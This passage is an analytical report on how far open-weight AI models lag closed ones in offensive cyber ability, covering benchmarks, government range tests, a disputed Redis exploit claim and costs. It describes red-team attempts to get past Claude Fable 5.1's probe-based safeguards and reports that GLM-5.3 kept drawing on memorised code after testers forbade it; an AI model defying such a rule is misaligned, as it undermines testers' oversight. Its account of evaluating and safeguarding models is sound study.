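As a result, the estimate of 7 months depends heavily on a few newer benchmarks. Epoch AI names ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the simulated networks of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic's own test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. Anthropic also ran its own models on the first two. Many of the other scores come from developers' reports, and the number of attempts varies from one to sixteen by benchmark. These problems make the number of months uncertain, and the wide interval reflects that fairly.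 It is much more certain that Mythos Preview was well ahead at building exploits, because the ExploitBench gap of 18 bugs to none is too large for any of these problems to explain.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested it and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, with extra conditions for large commercial services.

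Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20.

None of Kimi K3's exploits worked, so its 32% reflects partial progress. If the two institutes scored the test as the public leaderboard does, by the average number of milestones, 32% is about five of the 16. Reaching the code and triggering the bug are together worth five milestones. A model could therefore get that score by causing a crash on every bug and building no primitives, or by doing less on most bugs and building primitives on some.

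A score of zero out of 41 is also compatible with a small amount of ability. A model that could exploit 7% of bugs like these would still fail on all 41 about one time in 20. But a model that scores zero could not plausibly be close to the leading models, which exploit roughly 49%.

UK AISI and CAISI tested the American closed models with their safeguards disabled, and note that the public versions have them enabled. The comparison of 20 with zero therefore shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. For someone without special access, it may be more relevant that OpenAI's filters stopped GPT-5.5 entirely in ExploitGym, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits. A member of the public could use Kimi K3's full ability, which on V8 fell short of a working exploit.

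The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They also tested the model on a simulated corporate network, and it got all the way through in one of ten attempts.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' offensive security skills, ran Kimi K3 on its own machines and got similarly mixed results. Its report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, describes three sets of tests of increasing difficulty. Kimi K3 did well on short technical tasks, some of which involved memory corruption and browser exploitation. It was the first open-weight model to complete a scenario in CyScenarioBench, which tests attacks with several dependent stages. GLM-5.2 had often completed the first stage but never a whole scenario.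 On FrontierCyber, which tests open-ended research on real targets, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified success.

Completing one scenario is a modest result. On CyScenarioBench, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs and its successor, Mythos 5, completed 36.7%, according to Epoch AI's list of scores. But at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero. Irregular thinks Kimi K3 already has most of the basic security knowledge, and that the closed models' remaining advantage is reliability on long tasks. It singles out Kimi K3's skill at adapting published exploit techniques to new conditions, which may be relevant to what happened with Redis.

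### The Redis claim

Redis is a database that keeps its data in working memory, and many websites use it to speed up their pages. In the same week as the government assessment, a group of researchers said agents running on Kimi K3 had found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Redis in 90 minutes and turned one of them into a working exploit in 27 minutes. The Stack, a technology news site, identified one of the researchers as Chaofan Shou, a co-founder of the security company Fuzzland. The Stack reported that Redis issued seven security releases on July 23, after exploits that ran code on standard versions appeared in public. A day later, the researchers said they could also break 8.8.1, the newest of the seven.

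On July 27, Means (2026) replied for Redis in *Security update* that the published material documented three distinct flaws, not 19. Other researchers, apparently unconnected with the group, had already reported all three through Redis's bug bounty programme. The group had not sent Redis a report. Redis had rushed out open-source fixes for two of the flaws, in Redis 8.8.1, updates to six older versions, and an add-on called RedisBloom. The third flaw, also in RedisBloom, still had no open-source fix.

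| Claim | What is established |
|---|---|
| 19 unknown vulnerabilities | Redis confirmed three, all of which it already knew about |
| A working exploit | The exploit code was public, and The Stack reported that it worked; Redis confirmed the flaws without commenting on the exploits |
| 90 minutes and 27 minutes | Only the researchers' word |
| The work of Kimi K3 | Only the researchers' word |
| Redis 8.8.1 also breakable | Plausible, since one documented flaw had no open-source fix yet |

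Other people had found the three flaws first, but this does not count much against the model. Companies normally keep bug bounty reports private until a fix is out, so Kimi K3 is unlikely to have read them. The earlier discoveries do undercut the description of the flaws as unknown. The agents also had recent examples to learn from if they could search the internet. Coopersmith (2026), in *5 CVEs in Redis*, forwarded Redis's May 5 advisory on five other vulnerabilities to a public mailing list. Neither notice connects those five with the flaws from July.

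The most important unknown is how much of the work people did. Someone chose Redis, built the harness and decided which result to announce, and may also have steered the agents during the run. Redis's statement can't settle this because the company saw only the finished material, but a full log of the run would.

### Why one model can fail on V8 and succeed on Redis

Even if the researchers' account is right, it would not contradict the score of zero on ExploitBench, because the two tasks differ in several ways that all make the Redis task easier.

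The first is the target's defences. An exploit for V8 has to escape the sandbox, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also stopped at that step. Redis has nothing equivalent around its own memory. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 exploited 15 V8 bugs with the defences off and none with them on. Testing only with the defences on would not have shown that GPT-5.4 could do most of what a V8 exploit requires.

The agents were also free to choose their bug. ExploitBench assigns a model one bug at a time and counts each one it cannot exploit as a failure. A group that finds several bugs needs to exploit only the easiest one. If a model had an independent 10% chance of exploiting each bug, it would have a 27% chance of exploiting at least one of three and an 86% chance with 19. In ExploitGym, models sometimes switched bugs when they could. GLM-5.1 retrieved the secret 11 times but used the intended bug only four times,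 and GPT-5.5 succeeded by some other route in 90 of 210 cases.

ExploitBench also requires exploits to be reliable. Its grader gives credit only for three successes out of three under changing conditions, whereas a public demonstration has to work only once. Benchmark results also include every failure, while people who try a model on ten programs and succeed on one will usually announce only the success.

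Even within V8, the kind of bug greatly affected how well public models did, though it hardly affected Mythos Preview. Lee and Brumley found that several public models could build primitives from bugs in the handling of WebAssembly, a compact format for web programs, where the relevant code is fairly self-contained. None of the public models could do so from bugs in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript while it runs, because those bugs require reasoning about several stages of optimisation and their timing.

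Kimi K3's result of zero is therefore good evidence about heavily defended software such as browsers. Much of the software on the internet has weaker protection, and the Redis episode may be a better guide to it, though that episode is poorly documented.

### Open-weight models since August

In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model trained specifically on security tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's own results, in which GLM-5.3 ranked third on ExploitBench among the models Z.ai tested, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking doesn't show how far behind it was, or whether it ever achieved arbitrary code execution. GLM-5.3 beat both models on CyberGym with a score of 84.5%, but CyberGym gives credit for crashes, so that score measures an earlier component than exploitation. Z.ai at first gave the model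 only to selected security partners and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation.

Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports on Irregular's tests of the released weights. GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 attack scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. The headline refers to a separate test, in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws Irregular had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, and it continued to do so after Irregular forbade it. Memory could also affect results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, since some of their bugs have published exploits.

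The strongest evidence that open-weight models can build exploits for V8 comes from Kang, Gwon and Park's *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (November 2026). They tested Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and a July version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ExploitBench, focusing on the 21 bugs that Mythos Preview had exploited. When runs ended as soon as the model gave up, neither model achieved arbitrary code execution on any of the 21. In runs that continued past that point, for up to 2,000 turns, DeepSeek succeeded on two bugs and MiMo on five.

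| On the 21 bugs that Mythos Preview exploited | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of milestones, run ends when the model stops | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| Share of milestones, up to 2,000 turns | 51.8% | 67.0% |
| Arbitrary code execution, run ends when the model stops | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Arbitrary code execution, up to 2,000 turns | 2 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Average cost of a long run | $2.82 | $14.56 |

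By the same measure, GPT-5.5 had reached 58.6% of the milestones and Mythos Preview 91.1%, both within 300 turns. MiMo's 67.0% is higher than GPT-5.5's score, but MiMo had almost seven times as many turns. A MiMo run still cost only $14.56, less than a third of what Lee and Brumley paid for an average GPT-5.5 run and about a fourteenth of the price of a Mythos Preview run.

These results change how the zeros from earlier in the year should be read. Over 90% of both models' ordinary runs ended because the model stopped on its own, with most of the budget unspent. A zero from such a run partly measures persistence, which a patient user with downloaded weights can supply. Lee and Brumley had prompted models to continue and got little from the open-weight ones, but only within 300 turns. Kimi K3 might also have done better in July with a longer run. However, the 21 bugs are ones that a model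 had already shown to be exploitable, the gains shrank as the runs got longer, and both models made less progress on the other 20 bugs.

Five bugs out of 21 is also well short of what the best closed models can do, and *php2shell*, by Hacktron, describes a harder practical test that clearly shows the remaining gap. Hacktron gave five models a working exploit for two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind a majority of websites. The exploit has to be adapted to each site, and Hacktron asked the models to make it work against a copy of MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia.

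| Model | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Succeeded in 3 hours 28 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Succeeded in 6 hours 10 minutes |
| GLM 5.3 | Open-weight | Ran code on a local copy, but failed on the remote target after more than 20 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | Never reached the first step |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | Never reached the first step |

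This result covers one exploit and one target, and GLM 5.3 got further than a pass-or-fail score would suggest. But the models had a working example, so they did not have to devise the attack themselves. The open-weight models could not make the attack work on a system they could not inspect, which fits Irregular's view that the gap is mostly in reliability over long tasks.

On easier targets the order can reverse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports a November test by A Security, an Israeli company, on web applications with planted flaws. Each model ran the same four-agent system and worked through the same 100 leads. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, and GLM 5.3 found 86%. The best closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also found 86%, and GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that did worse. Each application had 14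 flaws, so 93% and 86% differ by one flaw. Safeguards may also have held the closed models back, as Hacktron suspected of Opus in its earlier comparison. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led this test at $0.81 per confirmed flaw, but it could not take the first step of the PHP exploit that GPT-5.6 Sol completed in an afternoon.

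## How many months open models lag: the AISI, Epoch and Vals tests

A lag expresses the distance between open-weight and closed models in months. The tester takes an open-weight model's score, finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the time between the two releases:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the earliest closed model with an equal or higher score

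Calculating the lag in months puts results that can't be compared directly, such as 32% on ExploitBench and 11 steps of a simulated network attack, on the same scale. Governments use the lag to estimate how long defenders have before anyone can download a model that does what only closed models can do today.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, compares the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, with earlier Claude models. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on February 5, a lag of 131 days, or a little over 4 months. In attacks on simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out on November 24, 2025, a lag of 204 days, or nearly 7 months.

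AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. It had earlier found a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The newer estimate leaves out its least favourable result, which came from the main network test. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks with a lag of 5 months. On the network test, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out 7 months earlier and was not among the leading models for cyber tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on that test must therefore have been more than 7 months.

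### Seventy short tasks

AISI sorts its 70 tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. The tasks cover vulnerability research and exploitation, web attacks, cryptography, and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

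GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels. The match is least certain at the top level, where solving one more task would raise the success rate by 12.5 points. AISI repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones, so the tight token limit in the first comparison doesn't explain the result.

AISI's figure of 4 months is an average across several skills, and AISI gives no separate lag for vulnerability research. The April tests and ExploitBench suggest the lag is shorter for spotting flaws and longer for building exploits. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't adapt its set-up to them. Two open-weight models roughly doubled their share of the milestones in Kang and colleagues' long ExploitBench runs, which shows that the underestimate can be large on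 some tasks.

### The Last Ones

The longer lag comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The main one, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, using weaknesses that AISI's experts planted. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

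GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. A better harness might solve a planning problem, but it would help less if the model didn't know the technique. AISI considers its range results weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has only a few ranges.

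Kimi K3 went further in July. In UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed every step in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have averaged about 15.

The lag depends heavily on how success is measured. Mythos Preview solved the range in April, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Kimi K3 was 100 days behind, counting from Mythos Preview's full success to its own. If the standard is success in most runs, only a minimum lag can be given for Kimi K3 so far, and it grows every day until an open-weight model meets that standard.

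### CAISI's two ratings of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also from July, rates the model's cyber ability as similar to Opus 4.6's, which matches AISI's result on short tasks. It rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about 4 months behind in cyber and 6 months behind overall.

The ratings come from item response theory, a statistical method that places the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task on one scale. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten:

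odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A model rated 400 points above the difficulty has odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance. The method can also rank models that have not all taken the same tests. CAISI used it to estimate a missing DeepSeek V4 Pro result from a subset of the tasks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
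|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% |

The mathematics test is saturated. GLM-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on it, so a lag calculated from that test alone would be close to zero. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as much as Opus 4.8. An index that includes many saturated tests can understate how far open-weight models lag on hard tasks.

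Public tests can have the same effect if a model has seen the answers in training. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of about two months at most. But on PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It tested the American models with their developers' filters switched off, so the lags reflect underlying abilities. In a separate test of safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, so its safeguards did little to limit access to the ability CAISI had measured.

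### Why Epoch AI's lags differ

CAISI found that open models lag less in cyber than overall, while Epoch AI found that they lag more. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the autumn, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the Cyber ECI score the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

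The choice of tests probably explains much of this. The Cyber ECI consists mostly of tests of exploit building, the component in which open-weight models are weakest. CAISI's cyber rating also uses ExploitBench, but combines it with puzzles and two older benchmarks. CAISI's overall rating includes PortBench, on which GLM-5.2 did badly. The two Epoch AI figures also describe different things, since the general lag is an average over several months and the cyber lag is for one model that came out after the big advances of April.

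The estimated lag for a single model can be very uncertain. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, a general score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, scored 153.5, so the lag was at least five months. But the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148.4 to 159.3. With a score at the bottom of that interval, it would have been behind GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, more than eight months earlier. With a score at the top, it would have beaten GPT-5.4 Pro, which was then less than seven weeks old. Some of the error is probably common to all the models, so the true uncertainty is smaller than this range implies, but a difference of one month between two estimates still means little. Epoch AI had put the general lag at three months in an earlier analysis, and the change from three to four is not good evidence that the lag grew.

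Other groups have used similar methods. In a study covered by The Decoder, Lyptus Research measured the length of the cyber tasks models can complete, in human working time, and found that open-weight models trailed by about 5.7 months. Mozilla used the same kind of measure for general tasks and found a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, though its figure is close to Epoch AI's. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general estimate, from December, with Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

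| Estimate | Abilities tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, ranges | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cyber, mostly exploits | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Several | 5.7 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
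| Mozilla | General | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

A short general lag is weak evidence about any one component. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag in the table, but it could not take the first step in Hacktron's test of adapting a PHP exploit.

### What the number of months leaves out

Testers usually calculate a lag on the day an open-weight model comes out, when it is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. On June 15, 2026, DeepSeek V4-Pro was still the better of the two open-weight models in AISI's analysis. It matched Opus 4.5, by then 203 days old, on the short tasks, so someone relying on downloadable models was nearly 7 months behind. GLM-5.2 cut the lag to a little over 4 months the next day.

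The calculation also works badly after a sudden advance. Suppose the best closed model scores 30 in March and a new one scores 60 in April. An open-weight model that scores 31 in August has a lag of four months, because the April model was the first to score at least 31. But its score is only about half the April model's and one point above the March model's.

AISI warns that its estimate does not predict when open-weight models will match the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's trend line, which would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026, gives a rough idea of how much the actual lag could differ from that estimate. If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind the trend line, they would reach Mythos Preview's level between March and June 2027, or 11 to 14 months after Mythos Preview. They could get there sooner by copying whatever made the advance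 possible.

In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". It gave GLM-5.3 as the example because that model can build complete exploits on its own. Barry's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag instead puts GLM-5.3 level with leading models from the first three months of 2026, before Mythos Preview. Both accounts could be factually right, since a model may be able to build some exploits and still succeed much less often. But the index is better evidence on whether GLM-5.3 had caught up, and Anthropic was writing about a competitor.

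The gap in ability behind a given lag also depends on how fast the closed models are improving. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task the leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the leaders can complete tasks 2^(L/4.7) times as long as a model that lags by L months can, which is 1.8 times as long for a 4-month lag and 2.8 times for a 7-month lag. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than AISI had projected. When progress speeds up, the same lag means a larger difference in ability, so the difference can grow even if the lag shrinks.

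The lag measured for the best open-weight model may not apply to the models a person can run. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that the set-up Mozilla lists for it needs at least 64 specialised chips. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best one for a single graphics chip 23 points below. Mozilla's four-month estimate is for models running in data centres. Most people would have to rent such a model from a hosting company, which may be able to see what they ask.

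### A downloadable model against a restricted one

In November 2026, Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, compared a downloadable DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved partners. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian article based on a WIRED report, describes two scenarios on simulated company networks. In the easier one, the model had to break into a network through a public website, and in the harder one, it had to break into one company's network and use it to reach another's.

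DeepSeek met 73% of the objectives and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met 81%. These are averages over the two scenarios, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian account of the test. Vals researcher Nikil Ravi said open-weight models were beginning to catch up with the restricted ones.

The results differed greatly between the scenarios, which the average does not show. In the harder one, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek met 21 (68%). If both scenarios count equally towards the averages, the results for the easier one can be calculated from the averages and these figures.

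| Scenario | DeepSeek | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Average of both | 73% | 81% |
| Harder scenario | 68% | 87% |
| Easier scenario (calculated) | About 78% | About 75% |

DeepSeek was therefore probably slightly ahead in the easier scenario and 19 points behind in the harder one. This fits Mediafax's statement that DeepSeek matched or narrowly beat the American model on some tasks. The results support Ravi's claim for simple break-ins, but much less for attacks that cross from one organisation to another. Neither article gives the number of times Vals ran each model, and a few lucky or unlucky runs could move these percentages by several points.

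### Zero Energy

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, shows how much results can change on a harder test. AISI published the results on December 1, 2026. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research and, unlike The Last Ones, has no planted route to the goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes its defences, which include encrypted or signed internal traffic, automatic protection on each machine, and a dedicated computer for administrators. The models started on a machine with network access but no login, and had to recover the stored form of an administrator's password in the research section.

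| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The five hours that several headlines reported for GPT-6.2 Astra was the time of its fastest run, which cost about $50.

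AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

The test was easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they did not have to break in from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. Some of the patches were out of date, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because the feature did not work well in the simulation. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI models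 crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools or a human guide could have improved them.

The results cover only three closed OpenAI models, so the open-weight lag on Zero Energy can't be measured yet. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless used AISI's findings to predict a lag of 4 to 6 months, and he expected open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so a lag of that length would put a comparable open-weight model between January and March 2027. This assumes open-weight models will match this advance as quickly as they matched the smaller ones before April 2026, an assumption AISI had warned against in July.

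### Why models that are level on one test separate on another

The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 both nearly completed the easier range, The Last Ones. This suggests the range left little room for a better model to show its advantage. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while its successors never failed.

Part of the explanation is that errors add up over a long task. Suppose one model completes each step of an attack 99% of the time and another 95% of the time. On a test of single steps, they look almost equal. But if an attack has 32 independent steps and allows no retries, the stronger model completes it in 72% of runs (0.99^32) and the weaker one in only 19% (0.95^32). Real models can retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others, so the true numbers would differ. Still, the calculation shows how a small gap on short tasks can accompany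 a large one on ranges, as with GLM-5.2, which lags by 4 months on short tasks and nearly 7 months on ranges.

A harder test may also require an ability that an easier one never uses. A model can succeed on The Last Ones by recognising known weaknesses and applying known techniques in the right order, but on Zero Energy it had to work out a way in that nobody had prepared. A model's score on the first kind of task doesn't reliably predict its score on the second, so DeepSeek's 73% on the Vals networks is weak evidence that it would make any progress on Zero Energy.

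A test can fail to separate models because it is too easy or too hard. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once, so a better model could solve at most two more. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the most difficult challenges on FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real systems. Tasks between these extremes did separate the two models. Success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber's easy challenges, and from 27% to 59% on the multi-stage attacks of CyScenarioBench. To find out whether an open-weight model has caught up, testers should use tasks that the leading closed models solve some of the time.

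### What an attempt costs

The price comparisons favour open-weight models more clearly than the ability comparisons do. An attempt in the Vals test cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak. In AISI's July tests, a full run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' list prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers.

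A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task if it needs more tokens. AISI therefore also compared the models' costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair | Closed model, per task | Open-weight model, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per task and 71 times cheaper for a full range run. It probably used more tokens than Opus on the same tasks, but this made little difference to its cost advantage. GLM-5.2 did better on cost per task than its range price would suggest.

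An open-weight model isn't always cheaper. In A Security's November test on web applications, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, the open-weight GLM 5.3 cost $10.49 per confirmed flaw, slightly more than Gemini 3.8 Flash at $9.54. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most expensive at $31.85. Those prices cover only the agents that tested leads, not the cost of finding the leads.

Running a cheap model many times can partly make up for a low success rate. At the prices in the Vals test, one attempt with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak would cost as much as 6 to 23 attempts with DeepSeek. If a cheap model had a 10% chance of completing an attack each time, as Kimi K3's single success on The Last Ones might suggest, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 47% in 6 attempts and 91% in 23. But more attempts would not help if the model stalled at the same step every time because it lacked a necessary skill.

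### Network attacks and vulnerability research

Repeated attempts are more useful in vulnerability research than in a network attack. A researcher can download a program and let a model examine it thousands of times without the program's maker noticing, whereas each attempt on a real company's network could alert its security team. AISI's ranges do not penalise a model for setting off alerts, so they understate the risk a real attacker takes by trying repeatedly.

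The two activities also start from different information. In most of the tests on FreeBSD, OpenBSD and curl, the models looked for flaws in source code. On The Last Ones, a model must find its way around a network, recognise weak points, and use each one to reach the next. Someone could be good at this without discovering a new vulnerability, because many real break-ins rely on stolen passwords, bad settings, and flaws with published exploits. A model could also be excellent at reading code and still lose track of a 32-step attack.

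Zero Energy is closer to vulnerability research, since the Astra models had to study protocols and operating system internals to find a way in. But AISI scored only whether they recovered the password data. The score doesn't show how many flaws the models found, whether those flaws were new, or how often the models suspected flaws that weren't there. A lag on Zero Energy would therefore reflect a mix of finding flaws, exploiting them, and moving through a network. It would not show which of these skills an open-weight model lacked.

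## One model at two levels of access: Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Testers often switch off a closed model's safeguards before measuring its cyber ability, as CAISI did with the American models it compared with GLM-5.2. Ordinary customers use the same models with the safeguards on and may get much less from them. Anthropic sells one model in both forms. Anyone can subscribe to Claude Fable 5.1, but only vetted people and organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.1 directly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, they have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

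### What Fable 5.1 will and won't do

A detector called a probe monitors Fable 5.1's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate model then examines the flagged conversation, and the two results together determine whether Anthropic blocks it. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead, so a subscriber who asks Fable 5.1 for an exploit gets no more than Opus 4.8 would provide.

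Anthropic lets everyone use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in source code. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship commercial software. Anthropic reasons that people with the source code are more often defenders, and people with only the compiled program are more often attackers. This distinction works better for commercial software than for open-source software, because attackers can read open-source code too.

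Trajectory Labs, one of the companies Anthropic hired to test these safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying and did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic describes getting past the safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

### From Mythos Preview to the 5.1 models

In April, Anthropic offered no public version of Mythos Preview and planned to test new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first. On June 9, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the two shared an underlying model, and that Fable 5 redirected certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

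In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Claude Enterprise customers could also have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, which looks for flaws and suggests patches. They get the model's findings but no direct access to it.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations (tbreak, 2026). Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Its safeguards also block fewer searches for flaws in source code than Fable 5's did. The public therefore gained more access to this kind of search in September, while exploit building stayed restricted.

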